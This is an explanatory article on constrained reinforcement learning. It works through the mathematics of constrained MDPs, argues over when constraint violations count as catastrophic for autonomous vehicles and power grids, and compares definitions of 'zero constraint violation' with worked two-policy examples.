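# Zero constraint violation in safe reinforcement learning, and why it matters for autonomous vehicles and power systems

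## Constrained reinforcement learning and its basic mathematics

Safe reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error to earn reward while keeping some measure of harm within a stated limit. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) defines the goal as maximising cumulative reward while satisfying safety constraints during both training and deployment. Most algorithms with a mathematical guarantee allow a small overshoot of the limit. "Zero constraint violation" means allowing no overshoot. *Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Approach* (Bai, Bedi and colleagues, 2021) justifies this requirement by pointing to power systems and autonomous vehicles, where a violation could be catastrophic. How much protection the requirement offers depends on what the limit applies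 to.

### States, actions, rewards and costs

In reinforcement learning, an agent (the controller) interacts with an environment in time steps. At each step the agent observes a *state*, which describes the current situation, and picks an *action*. The environment returns a number, the *reward*, and moves to a new state at random, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the chosen action. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state; a deterministic policy always chooses the same action in a given state. One run from start to finish is an *episode*. For tasks with no natural end, a *discount factor* $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 multiplies the reward at step $t$ by $\gamma^t$, which keeps the total finite. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward a hundred steps away counts for a little over a third of the same reward now. This model is called a Markov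 decision process, or MDP.

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) attaches a further number to each step, a *cost*, which measures whatever the designer wants to keep low. Write $r(s,a)$ and $c(s,a)$ for the reward and cost of action $a$ in state $s$. The expected totals under a policy $\pi$ are

$$J_r(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big],\qquad J_c(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\Big],$$

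and the task is

$$\max_\pi\; J_r(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_c(\pi)\le d,$$

where $d$ is the limit. A policy that meets the condition is *feasible*, or permitted. For any other policy the constraint violation is the excess, $J_c(\pi)-d$. The standard treatment is Eitan Altman's 1999 book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, in print with Routledge. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*, use the same form for episodes of a fixed number of steps and add up the costs without discounting.

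Both totals are averages over the randomness in the environment and any randomness in the policy. A single episode's cost may therefore exceed $d$ even under a feasible policy. Kushwaha and colleagues distinguish this expected-cost constraint from an instantaneous one, which must hold at every time step.

Papers use different sign conventions for constraints. From here on, a constraint means that a cost must be at most a limit. Bai and colleagues require an expected utility to be at least zero, and Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári (2022), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs*, require a "constraint reward" to reach a threshold. Setting the utility equal to the limit minus the cost converts a cost constraint to the utility form. If the limit is 10, a policy with cost 20 has utility −10 and violates the constraint in either notation.

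### Two policies and a coin

Suppose a controller can run one of two policies. Policy A has a reward of 10 and a cost of 20 per episode. Policy B has zero reward and zero cost. The limit on expected cost is 10.

Policy A breaks the limit, and policy B is safe but earns no reward. The controller can also toss a weighted coin before each episode and run A with probability $p$ and B otherwise. Its expected reward is then $10p$ and its expected cost is $20p$. The constraint allows $p$ up to one half, so the best permitted policy runs A and B with equal probability. Its expected cost is exactly 10, and its expected reward is 5, compared with at most 0 without the coin.

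This need for randomness separates CMDPs from ordinary MDPs, which always have a deterministic optimal policy. The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) gives an example in which the right amount of randomness depends on where episodes start. It has two states, left and right, and only the first step counts (the discount factor is 0). From the left state the agent may stay, for reward 0 and cost 0, or move right, for reward 1 and cost 1. In the right state it can only stay, for reward 1 and cost −1. The expected cost may not exceed 0. If three quarters of episodes start on the left, the best policy moves right from there with probability 1/3. Those moves add 0.25 to the expected cost, which the episodes that start on the right exactly offset. This policy earns an expected reward of 0.5, against 0.25 for the best permitted deterministic policy. If every episode starts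 on the left, nothing offsets the cost of moving, so the agent must always stay.

So the policy that is best overall breaks the limit when judged from the left state alone. *On constrained Markov decision processes* (1996) established that this can happen even when the optimal policy is unique. Constraints on expected frequencies can make an optimal policy violate Bellman's principle of optimality, the rule that the rest of an optimal plan must itself be optimal from the state reached. Constraints on each individual sample path do not cause this problem. An expected-cost limit applies to the average over possible futures, so low costs in some futures can offset excess costs in others.

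An optimal policy needs little randomness. *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* proves that, with $M$ constraints, some optimal stationary policy (one that depends only on the current state) uses at most $M$ more actions than a deterministic policy would. With one constraint, such a policy randomises in at most one state, between two actions.

### Occupancy measures and the linear program

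Tossing a coin between two whole policies looks different from following one policy that randomises state by state. The two turn out to be equivalent, and the argument for this also shows how to compute the best constrained policy. It rests on the *occupancy measure*, which records how often a policy visits each pair of state and action, with later visits discounted:

$$\nu_\pi(s,a)=(1-\gamma)\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t\,\Pr(s_t=s,\,a_t=a).$$

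The factor $1-\gamma$ makes the entries of $\nu_\pi$ add up to one. Expected reward is a weighted sum, $J_r(\pi)=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a}\nu_\pi(s,a)\,r(s,a)$, and expected cost is the same sum with $c$ in place of $r$. Both are linear in $\nu_\pi$.

They are not linear in the policy's action probabilities. Suppose an agent reaches a second state only by going left in the first, and receives a reward of 1 if it goes left again. A policy that always goes left receives 1, and one that never does receives 0. Going left with probability 1/2 in each state gives an expected reward of 1/4, because the two probabilities multiply, while tossing a coin once to choose between the first two policies gives 1/2.

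Not every table of numbers is an occupancy measure. The visits to a state have to match the ways of getting there, by starting in it or by arriving from elsewhere. With $\mu(s)$ for the probability of starting in $s$ and $P(s\,|\,s',a')$ for the transition probabilities, the balance is

$$\sum_a \nu(s,a)=(1-\gamma)\,\mu(s)+\gamma\sum_{s',a'}P(s\,|\,s',a')\,\nu(s',a')\quad\text{for every } s.$$

Any nonnegative table that satisfies these equations is the occupancy measure of some policy. The constrained problem is therefore to choose $\nu\ge 0$ to maximise $\sum\nu(s,a)\,r(s,a)$, subject to the balance equations and to $\sum\nu(s,a)\,c(s,a)\le(1-\gamma)\,d$. The objective and constraints are linear, so this is a linear program, which standard software solves efficiently at moderate size. The equivalence between the constrained problem and this linear program is one of the central results in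 Altman's book.

To get a policy back from the solution, divide:

$$\pi(a\,|\,s)=\frac{\nu(s,a)}{\sum_{a'}\nu(s,a')}.$$

In states the agent never visits, the choice of action is arbitrary, as *Initial Distribution Sensitivity of Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025) points out. The same formula answers the question about coin tosses. The balance equations are linear, so the average of two occupancy measures also satisfies them, and *Constrained Bilevel Reinforcement Learning via Approximate Lower-Level Responses* (2026) extends this to continuous states and to any average. In the two-step task, the half-and-half average corresponds to going left with probability 1/2 in the first state and with probability 1 in the second, because only the always-left policy reaches the second state.

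If an episode is a single choice between policies A and B, the program has only two unknowns, $\nu_A$ and $\nu_B$, which add up to one. The task is to maximise $10\nu_A$ subject to $20\nu_A\le 10$.

This ease depends on allowing random policies. If only deterministic policies are allowed, deciding whether a feasible one exists is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case efficiently. The proof in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* encodes the Hamiltonian cycle problem, the task of finding a round trip through a network that visits each point exactly once. States represent points, actions represent the links out of them, and leaving the starting point gives a reward of 1. A deterministic policy on $N$ states then has a return of exactly $1/(1-\gamma^N)$ only if it completes such a trip, and two constraints are enough to fix the return at that value. The post nonetheless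 acknowledges that there are reasons to want deterministic policies. A decision made at random is hard to explain, and it is hard to hold anyone accountable for it.

### The multiplier as a price

There is another way to handle the limit, which is to charge for cost instead of forbidding it. Choose a price $\lambda\ge 0$ per unit of cost, the *Lagrange multiplier*, and form the *Lagrangian*

$$L(\pi,\lambda)=J_r(\pi)-\lambda\,\big(J_c(\pi)-d\big).$$

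For a fixed multiplier $\lambda$, maximising $L$ over policies means solving an ordinary MDP with reward $r-\lambda c$, so any standard MDP method applies. Kushwaha and colleagues interpret a high multiplier at the optimum as a sign that the agent gives up a lot of reward to reduce the cost.

In the two-policy example, policy A scores $10-10\lambda$ and policy B scores $10\lambda$. A scores higher when $\lambda < 0.5$ and B when $\lambda > 0.5$. At $\lambda = 0.5$, both score 5.

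The *dual function* $g(\lambda)=\max_\pi L(\pi,\lambda)$ is the best score at each value of the multiplier $\lambda$. It is never below the best permitted reward, because the term subtracted in $L$ is zero or negative for a feasible policy and so cannot lower the score. Each $\lambda$ therefore gives an upper bound on that reward, a property called weak duality. In the example, the tightest bound is at $\lambda=0.5$, where $g$ equals 5, the reward of the half-and-half mixture. When the tightest bound equals the true optimum, as it does here, *strong duality* holds, and the $\lambda$ that gives this bound is the optimal multiplier $\lambda^*$.

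Strong duality is routine for convex problems, but the constrained problem is not convex in the policy, for the reason the two-step task illustrated. In *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) proved that strong duality still holds if rewards and costs are bounded and *Slater's condition* is met, meaning that some policy keeps its expected cost strictly below the limit. In their proof, averaging the occupancy measures of the best policies for two different limits gives a policy that respects the averaged limit and earns the averaged reward. The best permitted reward is therefore a concave function of the limit, which leaves no gap between the bound and the optimum.

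For A and B, the best reward is $d/2$ until the limit $d$ reaches 20, where A alone becomes permissible, and 10 from there on. The slope of this curve at a limit of 10 is 0.5, the same as the optimal multiplier, so one more unit of permitted cost raises the best reward by half a unit. Economists call this rate a shadow price, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) interprets the multiplier this way. Without the coin, the curve becomes a step, at 0 for limits below 20 and 10 from there on. At a limit of 10, the best permitted reward is therefore 0, while the dual bound is still 5.

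The distance between the limit and the lowest expected cost that any policy can reach is the *strict feasibility margin*. Vaswani and colleagues call it the Slater constant and treat it as a measure of the size of the feasible region. In the example it is 10, because B costs nothing. The margin caps the price. At $\lambda^*$ no policy scores above the optimum, and the safest policy scores its own reward plus $\lambda^*$ times the margin. It follows, as a short proof in *Cancellation-Free Constrained SquareCB for Safe Controller Selection* (2026) shows, that

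$$\lambda^*\le\frac{\text{best permitted reward}-\text{reward of the safest policy}}{\text{strict feasibility margin}}.$$

Here the right-hand side is 5/10, and the bound is exact. If the limit were 0, the margin would be zero too. The linear program would still have a solution (always run B), but every multiplier from 0.5 upwards would be optimal, with no upper bound. The same paper shows that a policy that breaks the limit can beat the best permitted reward by at most $\lambda^*$ times its excess cost. Policy A exceeds the limit by 10 and earns 5 more than the mixture, which is the most this inequality allows.

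Knowing the correct Lagrange multiplier $\lambda^*$ is not enough to solve a constrained problem as an ordinary MDP. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) spells out the reading of strong duality that suggests it is, and *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* explains what is wrong with that reading. With a multiplier of 0.5, policy A, policy B and every mixture of them have the same score, so an MDP solver given the correct multiplier may return A, whose cost is twice the limit, or B, which earns no reward. To identify the right mixture, we also need the policy to be feasible and the product $\lambda^*(J_c-d)$ to be zero, a condition called complementary slackness. Because the multiplier is positive, the cost must equal the limit of 10 exactly, and only the half-and-half mixture has that cost.

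Large systems compute action probabilities from adjustable parameters, usually the weights of a neural network, instead of storing a separate probability for every state and action. The resulting family of policies may lack the mixtures that the proof relies on, and *Sample-Efficient Constrained Reinforcement Learning with General Parameterization* (2024) notes that strong duality then does not hold in general. Paternain and colleagues found that the effect is limited if the family is rich enough. If it can match any policy's action probabilities in every state to within a total error of $\epsilon$, the occupancy measures differ by at most $\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$ in total, which is $100\epsilon$ at $\gamma=0.99$.

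### Near-optimal and nearly feasible policies

A learner that estimates the transition probabilities from data usually cannot find the exact optimum, so theorems allow a tolerance $\epsilon$. A policy is *$\epsilon$-optimal* if its expected reward is at most $\epsilon$ below that of the best permitted policy. It is *$\epsilon$-feasible* if its expected cost is at most $d+\epsilon$. Vaswani and colleagues call meeting both conditions *relaxed feasibility*. Their *strict feasibility* still allows the reward to fall short by $\epsilon$, but requires the expected cost to be at most $d$.

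The meaning of $\epsilon$ depends on how total rewards and costs are scaled. Bai and colleagues multiply these totals by $1-\gamma$, which keeps the total reward between 0 and 1, whereas Vaswani and colleagues leave them unscaled. At $\gamma=0.99$, an excess of 0.01 on the scaled measure equals an excess of 1 in total discounted cost.

With $\epsilon=1$ in the two-policy example, relaxed feasibility allows the coin to pick A with any probability between 0.4 and 0.55. At 0.55, the controller earns 5.5, more than the best permitted policy, but its expected cost is 11. Strict feasibility lowers the upper limit to 0.5.

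## Why a constraint violation can count as catastrophic

Researchers in this field began calling constraint violations "catastrophic" with very little argument. Bai and colleagues use the word in one sentence of their introduction, citing one paper on power grids and one on autonomous vehicles. *Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Concave Utility Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Bai, Bedi and colleagues, 2023) repeats the sentence, and *Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Bai, Bedi and Aggarwal, 2023) shortens it and keeps both references.

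Liu and colleagues make a more careful claim, which concerns harm during learning. In the earlier algorithms they wanted to improve, the total excess of expected cost over the limit can grow with the square root of the number of episodes, which they think "may be unacceptable" for vehicles and power systems. Ignoring constants, the total would be 100 after 10,000 episodes and 1,000 after a million, while the average excess per episode would fall from 0.01 to 0.001. Whether this is an improvement depends on whether the harm accumulates across episodes.

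The two papers that Bai and colleagues cite give reasons for wanting safety, but neither argues that a violation would be catastrophic. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Load Shedding of Power Systems*, Vu, Mukherjee and colleagues (2020) train a controller that cuts off some electricity demand after a fault so that voltages recover. Their concern is that reinforcement learning usually cannot guarantee the safety of the system it controls. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Vehicles through Parallel Constrained Policy Optimization*, Wen, Duan and colleagues (2020) worry that training may lead to "unforeseen accidents", and they class their own algorithm as approximately rather than strictly safe. Both papers bound an expected quantity.

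Other reasons given in the same literature for avoiding violations are even less serious. Bai and colleagues also mention limits on average power in wireless sensor networks and on queue length, where a breach slightly shortens battery life or lengthens a wait. *Policy-based Primal-Dual Methods for Concave CMDP with Variance Reduction* (2022), another paper with a zero-violation theorem, says only that a breach "may induce an unexpected cost".

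Readers therefore have to build their own argument that a violation can be catastrophic. It needs four premises: the harm is irreversible, reward earned elsewhere does not make up for it, the harm falls on outsiders or spreads, and exposure is so large that even a low violation rate produces violations regularly.

### What each premise contributes

In an average, good days offset bad ones. This is appropriate for transmission power. A sensor that transmits at high power in one hour and low power in the next uses the same energy as one that transmits at a medium level throughout, so a limit on the average covers everything the designer cares about. But a month of careful driving does not undo a collision. This irreversibility is a reason to count total harm and to distrust any measure in which safe episodes offset unsafe ones.

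Irreversibility alone does not make a harm catastrophic. Tyre wear is irreversible too, but people accept it because the journey is worth it. The second premise is that no such trade is acceptable for the harm in question. A constraint captures this only in part. No amount of reward justifies exceeding the limit, but cost below the limit carries no penalty, so the optimal policy uses the whole allowance whenever that increases reward. The half-and-half mixture of policies A and B did this, with an expected cost equal to the limit of 10. Someone who holds that no reward can compensate for a death should want a limit of zero deaths, because any positive limit allows some deaths in exchange for reward.

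One reason not to trade safety for performance is that the people who benefit are not the ones who bear the risk. An autonomous vehicle might shorten its passenger's journey by putting pedestrians at risk. On a grid, a disturbance can spread to customers far from where it began, so the operator's own losses are a poor guide to the total harm, and the designer may write a cost function that understates it.

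Liu and colleagues assume that the cost of a single step lies between 0 and 1, which makes differences in severity harder to represent. If every breach costs 1, a multiple collision at one time step counts no more than a scraped bumper. If the designer reserves 1 for the worst event and assigns 0.000001 to a breach a millionth as harmful, a tolerance of 0.01 on the total cost allows ten thousand of the smaller breaches. A designer can still represent severity with bounded costs, but the choice of tolerance then matters a great deal.

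A failure rate that looks negligible to each owner can mean daily failures when many machines are in use. Suppose a machine fails dangerously once in a million hours of operation, on average. One person who uses it for an hour a day would wait more than 2,700 years for a failure, but a million such machines, each used for an hour a day, would produce about one failure a day. Identical machines may also fail together. If a million vehicles run the same learned policy, they all share its mistakes, and many of them may encounter a situation that exposes one, such as an unusual road layout, in the same week.

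### Would a large penalty do the same work?

One objection is that a constraint is unnecessary because the designer could subtract a large penalty from the reward whenever harm occurs and use an ordinary learning algorithm. Vu and colleagues themselves note that a high penalty approximately solves the constrained problem.

The objection is right in one case, when the cost limit is zero and some policy achieves it. A sufficiently heavy penalty then selects the best zero-cost policy. With policies A and B, any weight above 0.5 per unit of cost selects B, which is correct when no cost is allowed. This is also the case where it makes most sense to call a violation catastrophic.

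Penalties become a problem when the only harmless policy is to do nothing. Policy B is harmless but earns no reward, like a car that never leaves the garage. With a limit of 10, no penalty weight reliably produces the half-and-half mixture of A and B, because the weight is a fixed multiplier. The agent chooses A when the weight is below 0.5 and B when it is above. Raising the weight too far to be safe therefore results in an agent that does nothing.

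The designer also doesn't know in advance the weight at which the controller switches from A to B. The value 0.5 comes from dividing A's reward of 10 by its cost of 20, and a learner discovers those totals only by interacting with the environment. Suppose the designer believes the cost is 20 and sets the weight at 0.6, expecting the controller to choose B. If A's true cost is 15, A scores 10 − 9 = 1 and beats B, so the controller runs A and exceeds the limit by 5. A constrained learner that discovered the true cost would run A two thirds of the time, keeping the average cost at the limit of 10.

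The right penalty is harder to guess when the harm is rare. A penalty of 1,000 for an event with a one-in-a-million chance per trip lowers the expected reward by only 0.001, which the gain from a slightly faster route could outweigh.

Experiments by Vu and colleagues offer some evidence on this point. Their baseline controller receives a fixed reward of −1000 whenever a voltage is still too low more than four seconds after a fault has cleared, and weighted penalties for shortfalls before then. In a simulated fault on a standard test grid, it missed the required recovery times at several points in the network. A second controller's reward included an extra safety term, whose weight was doubled after any training iteration with a breach and halved otherwise. This controller met the recovery times for that fault and for another at a location not used in training.

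Two faults are a small sample, and the second controller differed from the first in the shape of its safety term as well as in the adjustable weight, so the comparison cannot separate the two effects. It does illustrate how a large penalty can fail to cover the violations it is meant to prevent. The deadlines that the baseline missed fell within the first 1.5 seconds, before the −1000 penalty applied.

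A constrained method still weighs harm against reward. The weight is the optimal Lagrange multiplier, which in the example is the penalty weight the designer could not guess. With a constraint, people choose the acceptable failure rate and the algorithm works out the weight, instead of the other way around. A regulator can debate how many failures per million hours to accept much more easily than how many points of reward a failure should subtract, because the second number depends on an arbitrary scale and on transition probabilities that nobody has measured yet. This seems the better reason to prefer a constraint, and it also applies to harms well short of catastrophe.

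### Hard limits and graded limits

Many constraint violations harm nobody. Liu and colleagues give crossing the middle of the road as their example of a safety violation. A driver who crosses it on an empty road to pass a parked lorry violates the constraint but endangers no one. The same manoeuvre in front of an oncoming car may kill several people. A cost that records only the crossing is the same in both cases.

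The argument that a violation is catastrophic applies to *hard limits*, where any crossing is itself the harm or leads to it so directly that nothing afterwards can offset it. Contact with a pedestrian is an example. With a *graded limit*, harm grows with the depth, duration or frequency of the crossing, and a brief or shallow crossing may be acceptable. This harm is usually reversible, and a large gain may justify a modest excess.

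Engineers can write graded rules, such as the recovery standard that Vu and colleagues use, which allows low voltage after a fault has cleared but limits how long it may last. Voltages must return to at least 0.8 of their nominal value within 0.33 seconds, 0.9 within 0.5 seconds and 0.95 within 1.5 seconds. A voltage of 0.85 is therefore allowed at 0.4 seconds but violates the standard at 0.6 seconds.

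Such a schedule is still strict in that it applies to every fault. Vu and colleagues turn it into a safety function that is negative whenever a voltage leaves the permitted band, and require the *expected value* of that function to be at least zero. A comfortable recovery in one run can therefore offset a failed recovery in another, which the schedule itself does not allow.

Designers often constrain a warning sign of harm instead of the harm itself. In the method of Wen and colleagues, human experts design a risk signal that is usually large when the vehicle enters an unsafe state, and the constraint bounds the signal's expected total. A vehicle can enter an unsafe state without crashing, which helps training because a learner can observe and learn from thousands of near misses for every collision. However, a policy that exceeds the bound may do no damage, and one that stays within it may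 still crash occasionally. How closely the signal tracks the harm therefore matters as much as whether the excess is exactly zero.

Some constraints in this literature have nothing to do with danger. In one experiment in *Policy-based Primal-Dual Methods for Concave CMDP with Variance Reduction*, the agent's occupancy measure has to stay within a given distance of a demonstration. Exceeding that distance makes the agent a worse imitator. A theorem that guarantees zero violation applies equally to this constraint and to one on collisions, so it cannot explain why violating the collision constraint is more serious.

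### Tolerable failure rates

Safety engineers would object to the word "zero". IEC 61508, the International Electrotechnical Commission's general standard for electronic systems that perform safety functions, is based on the view that zero risk is unattainable and engineers can only reduce probabilities. A safety function is an automatic protective action, such as stopping a machine when someone opens its guard. The standard has four *safety integrity levels*, each with a target range for dangerous failures. For functions that operate continuously or more than once a year, the ranges are in failures per hour. The last column below applies these ranges to the earlier example of a million machines that each run for an hour a day.

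| Safety integrity level | Dangerous failures per hour | Failures across a million machines |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-5}$ | 1 to 10 a day |
| 2 | $10^{-7}$ to $10^{-6}$ | one every 1 to 10 days |
| 3 | $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-7}$ | one every 10 to 100 days |
| 4 | $10^{-9}$ to $10^{-8}$ | one every 100 to 1,000 days |

Even at the strictest level, a fleet of this size still has a failure about every three years. A dangerous failure does not necessarily cause an accident, because other layers of protection may catch it.

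Even a catastrophic risk can be tolerable. One scheme in the standard's guidance defines a catastrophic consequence as multiple deaths and rates the risk using six bands of likelihood. The risk is unacceptable in any circumstance if the event is expected more than once in 100,000 years, and acceptable as it stands if the event is expected less than once in ten million years. In this tradition, "catastrophic" describes how bad an event is and doesn't imply that its probability must be zero.

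The second edition of the standard (IEC, 2010) is still current, and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected date of the third. According to the draft of that third edition, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), the scale stops at $10^{-9}$ dangerous failures per hour because this is the best that relatively complex systems can achieve at present. No single system may have a lower target.

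The draft also concedes that there is generally no way to quantify the probability of *systematic* failures, which are built into a design, unlike random hardware breakdowns. It still allows engineers to claim the target rate if they have met all the other requirements. This is awkward for a learned controller, because a bad decision in an unfamiliar state looks much more like a design fault than a worn component. The draft covers one class of artificial intelligence software on its own, but covers a second class only together with the extra requirements of a separate specification. A developer therefore cannot simply assign a neural network one of the rates in the table.

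Setting the constraint limit $d$ to the tolerable failure rate answers the objection that zero risk is impossible. Suppose each episode is a one-hour trip that ends early if a dangerous failure occurs, and the cost is 1 if one occurs and 0 otherwise. The undiscounted expected cost is then the probability of a dangerous failure on a trip. With $d=10^{-6}$, zero constraint violation means that this probability is at most one in a million, so the million machines can still produce up to one failure a day on average without violating the constraint.

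Under this reading, the requirement can be met in principle, and even a small excess over the limit matters. An $\epsilon$-feasible policy with $\epsilon=0.01$ could fail with probability 0.010001 per trip, or about 10,000 times a day across the fleet, where the limit allows one failure. That tolerance is harmless for average transmission power, but here it is 10,000 times the limit of $10^{-6}$. It would have to shrink to a small fraction of $10^{-6}$ before the difference between nearly feasible and feasible stopped mattering.

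An expected-cost constraint is also a fairly natural tool here, because a tolerable failure rate is itself an average. However, it doesn't determine who bears the risk. A limit of one in a million, averaged over all trips, permits a policy that never fails on 99% of trips and fails with probability one in 10,000 on the other 1%. If those riskier trips all take place on the same unlit rural roads, the people who live there face a hundred times the tolerated rate, even though the policy satisfies the constraint.

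## What "zero constraint violation" can mean

An expected-cost limit averages over trips. Theorems about zero constraint violation often also average over things like the policies a learner tries and the random outcome of training. The several definitions in use also differ in whether they cover training or only the finished controller.

Suppose a learner runs $K$ training episodes, following policy $\pi_k$ in episode $k$, and then returns a final policy $\hat\pi$. As before, $J_c(\pi)$ is the expected cost of an episode under policy $\pi$, and $d$ is the limit on that expected cost. Let $d = 10$, and suppose every episode now has a cost of exactly 20 under policy A and 0 under policy B.

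### The policy that training delivers

The weakest definition covers only the finished controller:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[J_c(\hat\pi)\big]\le d.$$

$J_c$ already averages over episodes. The outer expectation averages over training runs, which produce different policies because the learner draws different random samples. Bai and colleagues prove zero violation in this sense. Their learner trains on a generative model, a simulator that returns a next state for any state and action, so a violation during training need not harm anyone.

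A training procedure that produces policy A half the time and policy B the other half has an average cost of 10, which satisfies the definition. But a company that trains once and installs the resulting policy in a thousand vehicles has an even chance of running the whole fleet at twice the limit.

*Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026) addresses this problem by bounding the probability of a bad outcome instead of the average outcome. It guarantees that $J_c(\hat\pi)\le d$ with probability at least $1-\delta$, where $\delta$ is a small number chosen in advance. Neither version implies the other. If 95% of training runs deliver a policy with a cost of exactly 10 and the other 5% deliver A, the high-probability version holds with $\delta=0.05$, but the average cost is 10.5.

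Both versions ignore constraint violations during training. A learner could run A in every training episode, deliver B at the end, and still satisfy either version.

### Averages over the training period

Another definition averages over all the policies tried:

$$\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}J_c(\pi_k)\le d.$$

This applies to the finished controller if the learner returns a *mixture policy*, which picks one of the $K$ policies at random and follows it for a whole episode. The mixture's expected cost equals the average above. If the learner returns its last policy instead, the expected cost can differ from the average, because that policy could be A.

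*Signed violation* adds up the differences between cost and limit and lets negative ones offset positive ones. The requirement is that

$$\Big[\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(J_c(\pi_k)-d\big)\Big]_+=0,\qquad\text{where }[x]_+=\max(x,0).$$

Papers also call this soft or weak violation. Dividing the sum by $K$ shows that, for a fixed number of episodes, zero signed violation is the same condition as an average within the limit. However, a small positive average excess can add up to a large total over many episodes.

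A theorem can also bound the signed violation after every episode, rather than only after the last. *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* (Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta, 2020) does this for some of its algorithms. A learner that runs A for 500 episodes and then B for 500 has zero signed violation at the end, but such a bound also has to cover its signed violation of 5,000 at the halfway point.

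Checking after every episode still doesn't rule out unsafe policies. If the learner alternates between the two policies, starting with B, the running total moves between −10 and 0, so it never becomes positive. After 1,000 episodes, the signed violation is zero, even though the learner ran a policy with twice the permitted cost in 500 of them.

This happens in practice because the multiplier in a primal-dual method tends to make the policy swing between too risky and too cautious. Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024) therefore point out in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* that the usual guarantees cover the final mixture policy but not the learning process. They also reject the idea that periods of extra caution can offset harms such as crashes.

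For a budget, however, the designer wants offsetting. *Primal-Dual Representation Learning for Low-Rank Constrained MDPs* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes signed violation as the standard measure for budgets and long-run averages. A limit on a sensor's average transmission power is one example.

### Counting only the excesses

*Hard violation*, which some papers call strong violation, sets each negative difference to zero before adding:

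$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big[J_c(\pi_k)-d\big]_+=0.$$

When the learner alternates between A and B for 1,000 episodes, each of the 500 episodes with A adds 10 to the hard violation, and those with B add nothing. The hard violation is therefore 5,000, while the signed violation is zero. If the alternation continues, the hard violation grows by an average of 5 per episode. Efroni and colleagues note that a bound on hard violation implies the same bound on signed violation, but not the reverse.

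A sum of nonnegative terms is zero only if every term is zero. Zero hard violation therefore means that every policy used in training was within the limit. Liu and colleagues define zero constraint violation as this condition with an allowance for bad luck:

$$\Pr\big(J_c(\pi_k)\le d\ \text{ for all } k=1,\dots,K\big)\ge 1-\delta.$$

The definition allows a failure probability $\delta$ because the learner estimates costs from random samples, and an unlucky sample can make an unsafe policy look safe. With $\delta=0.05$, up to one training run in 20 may include unsafe policies, and the definition does not limit how many there are or how far their costs exceed the safety limit.

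Many theorems show only that hard violation grows slowly, which is much weaker than showing that it is zero. At the square-root rate discussed earlier, a total of 100 after 10,000 episodes allows ten episodes with policy A, or an excess of 0.01 in every episode. *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs* (2026) improves on this growth rate, as its title indicates, but does not reach zero violation.

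The words "zero" and "bounded" can refer to different quantities. Liu and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every deployed policy has zero violation, but their bounded-violation result concerns the signed sum of violations. That sum could stay below a constant even if unsafe policies kept recurring.

### When the guarantee starts and which policies it covers

*Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has "Zero Constraint Violation" in its subtitle, but its learner may run unsafe policies during an initial estimation phase. With high probability, every policy after that phase is safe, so the total violation has a bound that does not depend on how long training continues. This is nearly as good as safety from the start for a simulated robot, but the estimation phase is likely to be the most dangerous part of training for a car on a public road.

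A learner may also run a different policy from the one a theorem describes, because it usually has to try actions that its current best policy would not take to discover how its environment responds. Zhou and colleagues distinguish the *return policy*, which the algorithm outputs in each round, from the *execution policy*, which adds random exploratory actions. Only the execution policy can cause a collision during training, because it is the one the learner runs. They prove separate bounds for the two policies. Ignoring constants, hard violation after 10,000 rounds is at most 100 for the return policies and about 3,200 for the execution policies, each with the exploration schedule that gives its best bound.

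Few algorithms that limit expected cost guarantee safety during training. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) lists representative algorithms and records whether each has a safety guarantee during training, after convergence, or both. Among the listed algorithms that learn by acting in the environment under a limit on expected total cost, only DOPE has both. The algorithm of Bai and colleagues has a guarantee only after convergence. Nearly all the algorithms listed for limits that must hold with certainty at every time step have both. An algorithm that learns *offline*, from a fixed set of recorded data, is safe during training because it takes no actions, but the policy it produces may still be unsafe.

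### From policies to individual runs

All the definitions so far judge a policy by its expected cost, so a learner can reduce its measured violation by choosing between policies at random instead of alternating between them. Suppose the learner tosses a fair coin before each episode to choose between A and B. The coin and the two policies together count as one policy with an expected cost of 10, so the hard violation falls from 5,000 to zero, even though the learner still runs A in about half of the episodes. *Model-Free, Regret-Optimal Best Policy Identification in Online CMDPs* (2023) relies on this substitution. Its algorithm takes several policies in turn, and choosing among them at random gives a bound on violation that does not depend on offsetting between episodes.

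The strongest definition avoids this problem by applying to what happens in each run:

$$\Pr\big(c(s_t,a_t)\le \xi\ \text{ for every time step } t\big)=1,$$

where $\xi$ is the limit on the cost of a single step. A slightly weaker version replaces 1 with $1-\delta$. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) requires such constraints to hold with probability one even during training, in which case the condition covers every step of all $K$ episodes. Wachi and colleagues mention planetary exploration and medical treatment as uses for this kind of constraint. They also discuss a version in which the limit changes over time, as a speed limit does along a road.

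In the weaker version, it matters whether $\delta$ applies to each step or to a longer period. If each step independently has a 0.001 chance of a violation, an episode of 1,000 steps has a 63% chance of at least one. A useful guarantee applies $\delta$ to the whole episode or, better still, to the whole training period.

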